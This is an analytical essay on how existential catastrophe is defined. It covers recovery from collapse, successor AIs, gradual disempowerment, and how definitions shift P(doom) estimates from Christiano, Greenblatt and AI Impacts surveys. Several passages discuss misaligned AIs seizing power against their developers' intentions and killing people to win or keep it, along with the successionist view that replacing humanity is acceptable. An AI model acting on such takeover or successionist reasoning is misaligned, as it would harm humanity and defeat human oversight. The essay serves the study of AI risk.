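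None of these cases closely resembles a worldwide collapse. The rest of Japan could send help to Hiroshima, and while Rome was shrinking, people in other cities kept using its books and technologies. The closest precedent for a loss of 90% may be the epidemics that followed European colonists to the Americas, which by one estimate killed that share of the indigenous population. The survivors faced conquest as well as disease, so we can't tell from their history how they would have recovered if left alone.

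A more specific worry is that survivors might lack the fuel to industrialise again. Britain industrialised on easily accessible coal, and people have since burned much of the world's supply of it. A Happier World expects humanity to recover even from a 99% loss, but warns that the 80 million survivors would find it incredibly hard to industrialise without such coal. The EA Forum post *Irrecoverable collapse* is more pessimistic. It mentions charcoal made from wood as a possible substitute, but leaves open whether that would work.

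Industry also might not begin again, even with enough fuel. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, which suggests that people will usually discover it in a suitable climate. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, which could mean that it needed a rare combination of conditions. This is weak evidence, though, because British methods spread too quickly for any other region to invent industry separately. Survivors would also know that engines and power stations were possible, unlike people in 1700.

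### If the population never catches up

Most of this reasoning assumes that the population would recover. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) use models of population growth to question the usual case for prioritizing extinction prevention. In their summary of the 2025 published version, they explain that this case depends on the world's population recovering at least partly from a lesser catastrophe.

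Whether a disaster permanently reduces the population depends on how the population grows. If it grows until it reaches a limit set by land and food, then after a disaster the survivors have plenty of both, so their numbers climb back to the limit and the loss is temporary. If each generation is instead a fixed multiple of the one before, a disaster that kills half of humanity also halves every later generation, and the population never catches up with what it would have been.

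If the value of the future is proportional to the number of people in it, d equals the share of people killed under this second kind of growth. An event that kills 90% would destroy 90% of the future's value, even if r were zero and every library survived. A population-loss definition and an expected-value definition with the same threshold would then cover the same events. Contrary to Parfit's view, the step from peace to the 99% war would also be larger than the step from that war to extinction.

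Europe's recovery from the Black Death looks more like growth towards a limit. But medieval families had many children whenever they could feed them, whereas people in rich countries now have few children despite having plenty of food. *Irrecoverable collapse* draws on work by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears to argue that a population need not rebound, and that technological progress depends on how many people there are. A small population might then stay poor for lack of inventors. However, groups that have larger families will make up more of each generation, and over many centuries their habits could spread until the population grew again. A billion years is more than enough time for that, so a permanent 90% shortfall seems unlikely, although a long delay would expose the survivors to further disasters.

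### Recovering to a worse world

Even a full recovery of population and technology could leave d well above zero. In a 2015 post for Open Philanthropy, Nick Beckstead argued that people who care most about the long-term future should try to prevent disasters that kill hundreds of millions, not only those that could kill everyone. He was responding to the view that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, with its prospects more or less unchanged.

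Beckstead thought that recovery was significantly more likely than not. His case depends on how much more likely the lesser disasters are than extinction. Suppose, with invented figures, that this century has a 10% chance of a disaster like the one in the example, which would reduce the future's expected value by 14.5%, and a 1% chance of immediate extinction. The expected loss is 0.10 × 14.5% = 1.45% from the lesser disaster and 1% from extinction. An event far below the cut-off for an existential catastrophe can therefore be a larger threat to humanity's potential than extinction.

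Beckstead's general reason for doubting a full recovery is that nobody really knows why the last few centuries brought such fast progress, including industry, democracy and the abolition of slavery. He compares humanity to a sapling whose owner has hardly ever grown one. If the sapling survived losing 40% of its branches, the owner still couldn't be confident that it would become a great redwood. The Black Death is little evidence that humanity would recover, because it struck before the rapid progress began and so couldn't have interrupted it. The influenza of 1918 and the world wars came later, but by his figures each killed no more than about 5% of humanity.

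Some of the routes he describes would raise r. Innovative science is concentrated in fairly few places, and scientists pass on much of their skill in person. A disaster that hit those places hardest might stall research for decades or end it permanently. During a long stall, people might exhaust essential resources, or a second catastrophe, caused by weapons that already existed, might wipe out a weakened humanity.

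Other consequences of the disaster would also raise d. Authoritarian countries might emerge stronger than open ones and later spread their values across the world. Wars between states might become common again. A violent and less capable society might then develop advanced AI, and Beckstead thought such a society would be much more likely than today's scientists to create a superintelligence with the wrong goals. In each case, civilisation could regain all its technology, and even settle other planets, but still lose much of the value its future might have had.

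But history may tend to follow much the same path whatever interrupts it. The historian David Christian told Beckstead that people in Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific had little contact for most of history, yet their societies developed along similar lines at different speeds. If so, a disaster might only delay development. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work, says some people expect civilisation to return to something like its previous state. It adds that neither the Black Death nor the Plague of Justinian obviously derailed humanity's long-term potential.

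Christian himself warned that many historians distrust claims that anything was inevitable. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued that Europe's industrial revolution needed an unusual scientific culture, without which no country would ever have built computers or nuclear reactors. The parallel histories are also better evidence about farming and cities than about tolerance or democracy, and a society that rebuilt its power stations from a manual would not necessarily hold elections.

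A disaster could also improve the long-term future, which would make d negative. Survivors might take the remaining dangers more seriously, or have more time to mature before they developed advanced AI. If the recovered future were 5% better than the original one, and r were still 5%, the share of expected value lost would be

0.05 + 0.95 × (−0.05) = 0.0025,

or only a quarter of 1%. Beckstead didn't think the benefits would be as large as the harms. People do cite the 1918 influenza when they argue for better protection against pandemics, he observed, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. He admitted that he couldn't formally justify this judgement, and nobody since seems to have found a good way to measure d.

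Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, considers both extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery unlikely but possible. In a comment on the post by A Happier World, he wrote that the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. If he is right, studies of seed stores and coal seams address the smaller part of the loss. A disaster that killed 90% of people could have an r close to zero and still count as existential at a cut-off of one half, if the society that emerged wasted more than half of the future's potential value.

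Beckstead thought AI might be an exception. After a pandemic or a nuclear war, the main threats to survivors in remote places would be hunger, cold and conflict with each other. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a superintelligent machine could search for people who threatened its goals, including those in bunkers. Different groups' chances of survival would then no longer be independent. And if the machines left the last 10% alive but kept control of the planet, r could be close to 100% no matter how many farmers and engineers survived.

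## Scenarios on which the definitions disagree

Machines could also take control of the planet and leave everyone alive. A definition based on population loss would not count this as an existential catastrophe, even though humanity might have lost its potential. The table below compares nine possible outcomes under four definitions.

The extinction column uses Greaves's definition, and the next column uses the forecasting tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. An event counts as lost potential if the best future still realistically possible is worth less than a tenth of the best one possible before the event. It counts in the last column if it removes more than 90% of the expected value of humanity's future, measured against extinction. Greaves would merge these last two columns, but they can give different results for a future that is far worse than the best one possible but about as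 good as anybody had reason to expect.

| Scenario | Extinction | 10% killed within five years | Lost potential | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster kills everyone at once and nothing replaces them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A war kills 90% of people and the survivors rebuild | No | Yes | No | No, if recovery was likely |
| A disaster kills 8% of people and civilisation slowly falls apart for good | No | No | Yes | Yes |
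| A cruel dictatorship takes over the world for ever without killing anyone | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AIs rule, living standards soar and humans never settle space | No | No | Depends on how much scale matters | Depends also on whether people would have settled space |
| Humans keep the Solar System and AIs take the rest | No | No | Depends on scale and on what the AIs do | Depends on the same things |
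| AIs with good lives replace humans | No | Only if they kill people quickly | No | No |
| Machines that feel nothing replace humans | Yes | Only if they kill people quickly | Yes, unless they create beings that can feel | Yes, with the same exception |
| Birth rates stay low until the last humans die | Yes, at the end | No | Once nobody can reverse the decline | Once a reversal becomes very unlikely |

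The collapse with a low death toll is harder to bring about than the table suggests, because a worldwide collapse can stay below the 10% threshold only if it is slow. Suppose that farming without industry could feed 500 million people. If the 7.4 billion survivors dwindled to that number over two centuries, the population would fall by about 6.5% every five years, and smaller families might explain much of the fall. If it took only fifty years, the population would fall by almost a quarter every five years, and many people would have starved.

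Whether a permanent dictatorship is an existential catastrophe depends largely on whether the dictator is cruel. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that society under a permanent dictator could range from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. A good outcome isn't guaranteed, since a dictator could learn what is right and not care, or could avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. But a humane dictator who stayed open to argument might preserve most of humanity's potential, so permanence alone doesn't make a dictatorship an existential catastrophe.

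### Humans keep the Solar System

Suppose that superintelligent AIs take every other star system within reach and leave the Solar System to humanity. People live there in peace, without poverty or disease, but they can never expand or challenge the AIs. Nobody has died, so this is not a catastrophe under either the extinction or the population-loss definition. Users of the forum LessWrong have argued at length about whether it is an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

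Those who think losing all but one star system would be an existential catastrophe point to the size of the loss. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If the value of the future grows in proportion to the resources people use well, keeping only one of them would be practically as great a loss as extinction. The expected loss would be enormous even if humanity would probably never have left the solar system. A one in a billion chance of settling all those systems would still give an expected 10¹³ systems, ten trillion times what humanity kept.

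Their opponents judge this future by how people's lives go. Nobody in it is worse off than people are today, and nearly everyone is much better off. They find it absurd to put the loss of galaxies that nobody has ever visited in the same class as the violent death of everyone alive. They also appeal to ordinary English, in which a war is "existential" for a country if it could destroy the country, not if it merely limits its growth. The usual reply is that English already has the word "extinction", and that Bostrom wanted a term that also covered other permanent losses.

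The two sides also disagree about whether humanity ever had the potential to settle other galaxies. One view holds that it did, because humans are the only intelligent species known to exist and could eventually build the ships. On the other view, another disaster might have come first, debris in orbit might have blocked the way into space, or people might have decided that the journey wasn't worth making. A civilisation that chose to stay on Earth and flourished would hardly seem doomed. These are good reasons to lower the probability that humans would have settled space, but if value is proportional to resources, that probability would have to be extremely low before the loss stopped mattering.

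Whether this counts as a catastrophe may also depend on what the AIs do with everything they take. Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which can include AIs that humans built. If the AIs fill the galaxies with good lives, Earth-originating intelligent life may have kept its potential, even though humans have only a tiny share of it. Many people who are content for humans to keep only the Solar System would probably change their minds if the AIs turned everything else into paperclips.

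Sparing the Solar System would be only weak evidence that AIs cared about what people care about, because they would give up almost nothing by leaving humanity one system in 10²². A more hopeful argument is that AIs that spared it for people's sake would have to share some human values, and so would probably do something worthwhile elsewhere. But MacAskill and Assadi describe a possible scenario in which a superintelligence conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas, while creating a future of almost no value.

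The AIs might also leave humans a larger share. Forethought estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies. If humans kept 5% of them, they would have a billion galaxies. But if value is proportional to resources and the AIs wasted the rest, 95% of the possible value would be lost. With a cut-off of 90%, this would be an existential catastrophe, even though the people living in those billion galaxies might not see it as one.

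### Which world to compare it with

Much of this argument is about which world to use as the baseline for judging the outcome. The Solar System future is a great improvement on today's world, but it may be a nearly total loss compared with the best future humanity could have reached.

*Levels of Doom*, a LessWrong post on outcomes between a near-ideal future and extinction, observes that many people already feel both disempowered and fine. A citizen with one vote among millions has very little say in where civilisation goes, and that citizen's life might feel much the same if AIs made the large decisions instead of distant politicians. The post sets a higher standard for a good future, in which people can become far more capable than humans are now if they want to, with no permanent limit on how much they matter. A future in which humans kept the Solar System but could grow only into "ornamental"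 roles would not meet that standard.

Today's world is an attractive baseline because it is familiar and because a catastrophe normally makes things worse than they were. Measured against that baseline, a world that stayed at today's level for ever, with today's wars and diseases, would involve no loss. Today's world may also be a low standard. Forethought argues that people are living through a moral catastrophe now, partly because farming makes tens of billions of animals a year live in misery. It suggests that this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.

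Under one compromise from the LessWrong debate, a future would be catastrophically poor if its total value were no more than a thousand times that of the happiest billion human lives in 2024, the equivalent of a trillion very good lives. MacAskill and Assadi's "common-sense utopia", a happy world of a hundred billion people, would pass this threshold in about a thousand years if everyone lived for a century.

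Under this fixed bar, a wonderful civilisation doesn't count as a catastrophe, but neither do some futures that achieve little and pass the bar only by lasting a long time, which people who study existential risk want to call catastrophes. Suppose the frozen world has eight billion people at a time, each living for a century, with lives on average a tenth as good as the happiest ones. It would pass the same bar after about 125,000 years, so a stagnation that lasted a million years would not count as a catastrophe.

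### Pleasant but mediocre futures

Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) separates two questions about the long term. "Surviving" is the chance of avoiding a future worth almost nothing, and "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if humanity avoids one. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* counts a takeover by "valueless superintelligence" as a failure to survive, even if it leaves people alive. A pleasant but mediocre future would normally count as surviving without flourishing.

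MacAskill gives illustrative figures close to his own views. Humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving, but the future it then gets is worth less than 10% of the best feasible one. Taking exactly 80% and 10%, and giving the best feasible future a value of 100, the expected value of the future is

0.8 × 10 = 8.

Suppose an event locks in a pleasant future worth 5, while extending today's world for just as long would be worth 1.

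| Baseline | Value of the baseline | Value of the pleasant future | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's world, continued | 1 | 5 | Five times as good |
| What people had reason to expect | 8 | 5 | 37.5% worse |
| Best feasible future | 100 | 5 | 95% worse |

With a 90% cut-off, the event is an existential catastrophe only when compared with the best feasible future. To count under the expected-value definition, it would have to lock in a future worth less than 0.8. Oddly, the more certain people are that humanity will waste its opportunities, the smaller the loss under this definition when an event locks in a mediocre future, because they already expected little.

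Forethought has a simple model of why most futures might be mediocre. It multiplies several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, to get a future's value, so a very low score on any one of them makes the value low. A world of happy and free clones might fall far short of the best future because it lacks diversity. In a version with five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the best feasible future scores about 0.48. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, about 7% of that.

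More than three quarters of the futures in this model would be existential catastrophes if judged against the best feasible future. But the average score is about 0.03, so the future that scores 0.034 is slightly better than people should expect. Calling it an existential catastrophe would mean calling almost any outcome one.

The model leaves out people's efforts to reach a good future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. People might likewise work out what the best futures are and aim for one. If they had been likely to succeed, the expected value before the lock-in might have been 60 instead of 8. Locking in the future worth 5 would then remove about 92% of that value, enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Whether a mediocre future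 counts under the expected-value definition therefore depends partly on how well people would otherwise have done at reaching a better one.

The value of the pleasant future also depends on how much scale matters. If value is proportional to resources, an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would have only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Common-sense utopia, which Forethought pictures as confined to the Solar System, would have far less. If value instead has a low upper limit, common-sense utopia might be close to the best possible future.

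Forethought doubts that many views with an upper limit on value are so easily satisfied. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity contributes only a tiny part of the total, and over such a small range value still grows roughly in proportion to resources. If the limit applies to humanity's own effects, but good and bad things are added up separately, then misusing as little as one part in 10²² of all resources could keep a future from being mostly great. Common-sense utopia is therefore nearly ideal on only a fairly narrow set of views, though these include the one many people hold before they consider the scale of galaxies.

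These fractions can be misleading. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against treating a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one as barren or hollow, since even our own world without any harm or pain might score no higher. The warning about tone is fair, but it doesn't settle how to classify such a future. If "almost nothing" means almost nothing compared with the best feasible future, someone who thinks value is proportional to resources has to put common-sense utopia in the same class as extinction.

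A reader of Forethought's summary of *Beyond Existential Risk* thought that this class might be very large, because most things people could lock in that lead away from the best outcomes would plausibly leave less than 10% of the value and so count as existential catastrophes. This may be right, but the term would then cover many worlds in which people live long and happy lives. It seems better to call these futures large losses of potential, and to keep "catastrophe" for those that are also bad, or nearly empty, by a standard that the people in them could recognise. This departs from Bostrom's definition, which has no such second test.

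The case of AIs that rule humanity well but keep it on Earth also raises a problem of timing. A failure to settle space has no particular date, but Greaves notes that an event can make settlement much less likely, and that such an event could count as an existential catastrophe. If the AIs' rise to power ruled out settlement, and scale matters a great deal, the catastrophe happened when they took over, perhaps just as living standards began to rise sharply. If people would never have left Earth anyway, the takeover didn't deprive them of other galaxies, and under the expected-value definition it might even have been a large gain.

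### When successors replace humanity

Human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe. Greaves allows that an AI could replace *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species without disaster if it had intelligence and sentience (the capacity to feel), the two properties that she thinks make humans special. Bostrom, quoted by Convergence Analysis, says much the same about descendants too altered to interbreed with today's humans.

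Forethought includes the same idea in its definition of extinction, which requires that the human population fall to zero and that no "morally valuable successor" replace it. The forecasting tournament's definition has no such exception, so humanity would count as extinct once fewer than 5,000 humans remained, even if trillions of happy digital minds considered themselves its descendants.

Whether replacing humanity meets the population-loss definition's 10% threshold depends on how the replacement happens. Suppose that over several centuries people have fewer and fewer biological children and raise digital ones instead, until the last human dies of old age. Nobody has killed anyone, so the population-loss definition doesn't apply. Now suppose that AIs kill all eight billion people in a week and then build an equally good civilisation. The population-loss definition counts this as the worst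 catastrophe possible. Neither case is an existential catastrophe under the potential definition, because both lead to equally good futures.

Many people would find that verdict on the massacre intolerable. A defender of the potential definition can reply that "existential catastrophe" doesn't measure everything that can go wrong, and that killing eight billion people would still be the greatest crime in history. The verdict relies on the same arithmetic as Parfit's argument, which counts the dead as few compared with the people still to come. Anyone who refuses to weigh murders against future lives has a reason to reject the definition, at least as a guide to which events are worst.

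In practice, the massacre would also be strong evidence that the successors would not create a wonderful civilisation, though they still might. Ord focuses on humanity and its heirs because they can respond to moral reasons, and AIs that had just killed everyone would have shown little sign of this ability.

The peaceful replacement is also difficult because people disagree about what makes a life good. Forethought describes "happiness machines" that are always blissful but have no real autonomy and never grow. If wellbeing consists only of pleasant experience, a universe full of them might be close to ideal. If it also requires things like knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, such a universe has lost almost everything of value. A future of billions of copies of one excellent life raises a similar question about the value of diversity. According to the table, AIs with good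 lives carry on humanity's potential, but two people could disagree about whether the same AIs had good lives.

Some people think human values are distinctively important. Forethought imagines a society that gives digital beings full rights, including the vote. Because their population grows faster, they soon hold a large majority and control most of how society works. Nobody has broken a law or harmed a human. Someone who thinks human values are irreplaceable might see this as the loss of almost everything worthwhile, while someone who welcomes the new citizens would see an ordinary transfer of power between generations.

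*Levels of Doom* uses "successionist" for a person who hopes for superintelligence for its own sake. Telling a successionist that humans might die out does little to change their mind, since they don't think the value of the future depends on humans being in it. They could accept the potential definition and disagree with Ord only about who counts as an heir.

Replacement by machines that feel nothing is a clearer case of catastrophe for most people, though the definitions reach that verdict differently. Greaves's definition of extinction includes the word "sentient", so replacement by such machines is extinction. Bostrom's 2013 definition mentions only intelligent life. If intelligent machines count as life, intelligent life has not died out, and the verdict depends on the other half of his definition, which concerns the potential for "desirable" development. A civilisation of machines that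 admired and enjoyed nothing would presumably not count as desirable. But someone who thinks wellbeing is getting what one wants might give some credit to machines that achieved their goals.

Greaves describes an exception in a footnote, in which machines that feel nothing kill off humanity and then create large numbers of other beings with very good lives. The extinction definition, usually the narrowest of the four, would count this takeover as a catastrophe because sentient life that began on Earth would have ended. The potential definition need not, because the long future would still contain what made it valuable.

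### Losing the future gradually

All four definitions describe an event, but humanity could lose control of its future without one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for roughly 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders.

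AI could remove this dependence one step at a time, even if no AI plans to take over. Companies that let AI make decisions outcompete those that insist on human oversight. As machines do more of the work, people earn less and have less influence over what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already the case in some oil states. It can also use automated police forces, which don't refuse orders. Attempts to fix one problem can make another worse. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people come to depend on it just as it stops needing them.

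Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may stay rich or grow richer, but almost all economic activity eventually serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "an enormous loss of human potential", even though quality of life need not fall below today's level, because people could no longer direct resources to their own ends. In "absolute disempowerment", AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford to live. This could end in extinction, but the deaths might come too slowly to reach 10% of the population in any five years.

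As with keeping the Solar System, whether relative disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the baseline and on what the machines do with the resources. It is also much harder to date. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event behind it. If the expected value of the future falls by 5% a year for 45 years, it loses 90% in total, although no single year's loss comes close to an existential catastrophe.

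One of the definitions that Greaves considers can account for the slow decline. It determines whether a catastrophe happened between two dates by comparing expected value at each. If the dates are 45 years apart, the decline just qualifies. Treating the whole process as one long event, as historians do with the fall of Rome, gives the same result. Either way, the catastrophe spans a period rather than occurring on a single day.

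Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of a drift towards disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the protests, political movements and laws with which people have often changed the course of a technology. The expectation of advanced AI might cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrived. The drift could then slow down, reverse or take different paths in different countries.

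This objection affects the classification as well as the forecast, because a drift that people can still reverse has not destroyed their potential. Kulveit and colleagues expect reversal to become harder with time. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and a state with advanced AI might predict and stop unrest before it had any effect. The two accounts are compatible if resistance works at first but not later. Humanity would then lose its potential when resistance could no longer succeed, though people might go on voting and protesting for years afterwards. If they fought instead, the war could kill more than 10% of humanity, and a decline that began without violence would then count as a catastrophe under the population-loss definition too.

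A decline through low birth rates could be slower still. If each generation were two thirds the size of the one before, it would take about 36 generations, or roughly a thousand years, for the population to fall from eight billion to fewer than 5,000. For most of that time, any generation could choose to have larger families. In Ord's terms, people would be wasting humanity's potential without destroying it. Expected value could fall much earlier, once people became very unlikely to change course. Larger families would probably spread again long before the end, so this scenario is more useful as a test of the definitions than as a forecast.

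A comment on *Levels of Doom* mentions an online poll about a much faster version, in which everyone alive has a happy life and dies of old age, but no more babies are born. The decline would be irreversible, and humanity would die out in little more than a century. If nothing took humanity's place, this would be an existential catastrophe under the extinction, potential and expected-value definitions. It would not be a catastrophe at all under the population-loss definition, because nobody was killed.

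## How the definition changes the estimated probability of AI doom

Someone with settled views about AI can still give several probabilities of doom, one for each outcome they might mean by the word. In 2023, after people misinterpreted a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast, Christiano wrote down a separate estimate for each outcome. He thought people were confusing death with a bad future, although AIs might take control without killing everyone. He thought they were also confusing dying because of AI with dying soon after it arrives. AI could speed up technological change so much that something else, such as a more destructive war, kills people soon afterwards.

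### Christiano's figures from 2023

Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems governing the world without sharing people's values or caring much about helping them. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that could make human labour obsolete, and "most people" to mean more than half. His estimates account for the efforts people would make to prevent these outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
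|---|---|---|
| AIs take over | 22% | 15% for AIs that people build, 7% for smarter AIs that those AIs build |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover, 9% from other causes such as war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover, 9% from the other causes of mass death, 15% from other failures |

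The other failures included a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments and people somehow driving themselves crazy. The three totals overlap because 11 percentage points of the takeover probability also count as mass death. The next table divides the 46 points into parts that don't overlap.

| | Most people die within ten years | Most people survive the ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 11 | 11 |
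| War, terrorism and similar causes | 9 | 0 |
| Other permanent failures | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 20 | 26 |

Christiano's P(doom) was 20% if doom means that most people die and 46% if it means that humanity loses its future for good, although his beliefs about AI were the same in both cases. The 26-point difference comes from futures in which most people are still alive after ten years. Christiano also wouldn't describe deaths from a war that followed AI as deaths "from AI". His estimate was 11% if only deaths caused by a takeover count.

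These figures only roughly match the definitions. A takeover that killed a third of humanity would fall in the right-hand column but still pass a 10% threshold, so Christiano's probability of a catastrophe by that threshold was probably above 20%. The 46% may be too high for the lost-potential definition. Christiano thought that a future under AI rule might not be objectively terrible, so some takeovers may leave more than a tenth of humanity's potential intact. He also treated mass death without a takeover as nearly always meaning extinction, and later admitted that this was imprecise. If the survivors rebuilt in all such cases, the total would fall from 46% to 37%.

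Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. That variation is about as large as the gap between his 20% for most people dying and his 46% for an irreversibly spoiled future, but it doesn't explain the gap. He counted every future in which most people die as one that humanity has irreversibly spoiled, so on any given day the second figure had to be at least as high as the first.

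One reader put the probability of an irreversible failure at 80% to 90% and believed Christiano's estimate was closer to 20% than to 50%. The two disagreed less than the reader had thought.

People can also agree more than their P(doom) figures suggest. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at no less than 9%. A commenter on Christiano's estimates put doom at 60% and extinction by 2050 at 10%. The commenter's P(doom) is five times Buterin's, but their probabilities of extinction by 2050 are nearly the same. Most of the commenter's 60% is for disasters that come after 2050 or leave survivors.

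### How many people would die in a takeover?

On Christiano's figures, half of all takeovers kill most people within ten years. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a more detailed estimate in 2025. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs, which act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, have seized effectively all power. He then puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of the people now alive to die on average. The expected share of people who die is therefore

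0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.5125,

or about half.

The expected share of humanity killed by AIs doesn't determine the chance of extinction. If a coin toss decided whether AIs killed everybody or nobody, the expected share would be one half and the chance of extinction would be 50%. If AIs were certain to kill exactly half of humanity, the expected share would still be one half, but the chance of extinction would be zero.

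Greenblatt's two figures leave open how likely most people are to die. If every takeover short of extinction killed exactly 35% of people, only extinction would kill a majority, and the chance of that is 25%. But the same average of 35% could come from killing just over half of humanity in 70% of those cases and nobody in the rest. The chance that most people die would then be

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.775.

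The chance that more than 10% of people die could be anywhere from about 46% to 100%, even with no time limit on the deaths. So a forecaster who reports only expected deaths has not given a probability of doom under any definition based on population loss.

Greenblatt considers three ways in which people might die. The AIs might kill people in order to win or keep power. They might want people dead for its own sake, which he thinks unlikely. Or they might build factories and power stations on such a scale that they boil the oceans or take the Earth apart, and people die as a by-product. He puts the chance of extinction from this industrial expansion at 15%, from a wish to kill at 4%, and from the takeover itself at 5% if the expansion doesn't cause extinction first. Treated as independent, these give

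1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.22,

which is close to his rounded 25%.

The main reason to expect survivors is that sparing people would take the AIs little time and few resources. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use far less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a slight preference for human survival might be enough for the AIs to spare people. They might have picked up such a preference in training, or other beings who cared about humans might offer them something in return for keeping people alive.

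Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight reason to spare people, and about 80% likely that a slight reason would be enough to protect people from the expansion. Together these give a roughly 70% chance that people would be protected from the expansion for this reason. A slight reason might not be enough if the AIs were very impatient, were racing each other for resources, or never got round to sparing people. It would also do little to protect people during the takeover, when killing them might help the AIs win.

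One reader estimated at most a 10% to 15% chance that the AIs would care about people even a little. The reader argued that if training went well enough to give AIs a real concern for people, they probably wouldn't take over. This is a serious objection to the 85% estimate, though an AI could presumably pick up a little of its makers' concern for people and still want power.

Another reader, Levin, expected AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Levin's estimates cover all futures with advanced AI, whether or not there is a takeover.

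| Outcome | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| AI kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| AI kills fewer than 1% of people | 63% |

Levin put expected deaths given a takeover at about 89%, against Greenblatt's 50%. One can reproduce this figure by counting the first two rows as takeovers and assuming that half of humanity dies in the second:

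(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 37 ≈ 0.89.

On the same reading, 29 of every 37 takeovers, or 78%, leave at most a tiny remnant.

Levin argues that AIs are unlikely to kill about half of humanity, rather than far fewer people or nearly everyone. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle are deadly to only some of the passengers. People would also fight back if the oceans began to boil, so the AIs would either lose or have a reason to kill the survivors. Armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, after which deaths rise steeply. The comparison with airliners is weaker than the point about resistance, because an AI, unlike a crashing plane, could choose to kill only the people who threatened it.

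If Levin is right, few disasters would kill between 10% and 90% of people, so setting the death threshold at one figure or the other would barely change the probability of doom, whereas on Greenblatt's view it could change it a great deal. Neither view makes much difference to the probability if doom means lost potential. Greenblatt expects that a takeover would probably make the future much less good even if everybody survived, and a remnant of humanity kept in a zoo would have lost nearly all its potential without being extinct.

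In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying that 35% by Greenblatt's estimates gives about a 9% chance of extinction and expected deaths of about 18% of humanity. Shlegeris could therefore truthfully report a P(doom) of 35% or 9%, depending on whether doom means takeover or extinction.

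### What the surveys asked

The most widely quoted survey figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that has repeatedly surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. Each respondent received a general question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

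| What respondents estimated | Number who answered | Median | Share who gave at least about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
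| The chance that the long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The first three questions combine extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who thought extinction 1% likely and disempowerment 9% likely would give the same answer as one who thought extinction 9% likely and disempowerment 1% likely. Yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the mean answer for the next 100 years, 14.4%, as an "extinction risk". A reader could take this to mean that researchers put the chance of everyone dying at 14.4% on average, when some of them may have been thinking mainly of a world in which people survived without power.

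The question about losing control is narrower than the first question, since AI could also cause extinction in other ways, such as by helping people fight a war. Its median answer should therefore be no higher, but it was twice as high, and AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2022. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Some of the difference may be chance, because many people answered close to 5% or 10%. Naming a particular route to disaster may also have made it easier to imagine. Differences of a few points between surveys are therefore too small to show that respondents care which definition they are given.

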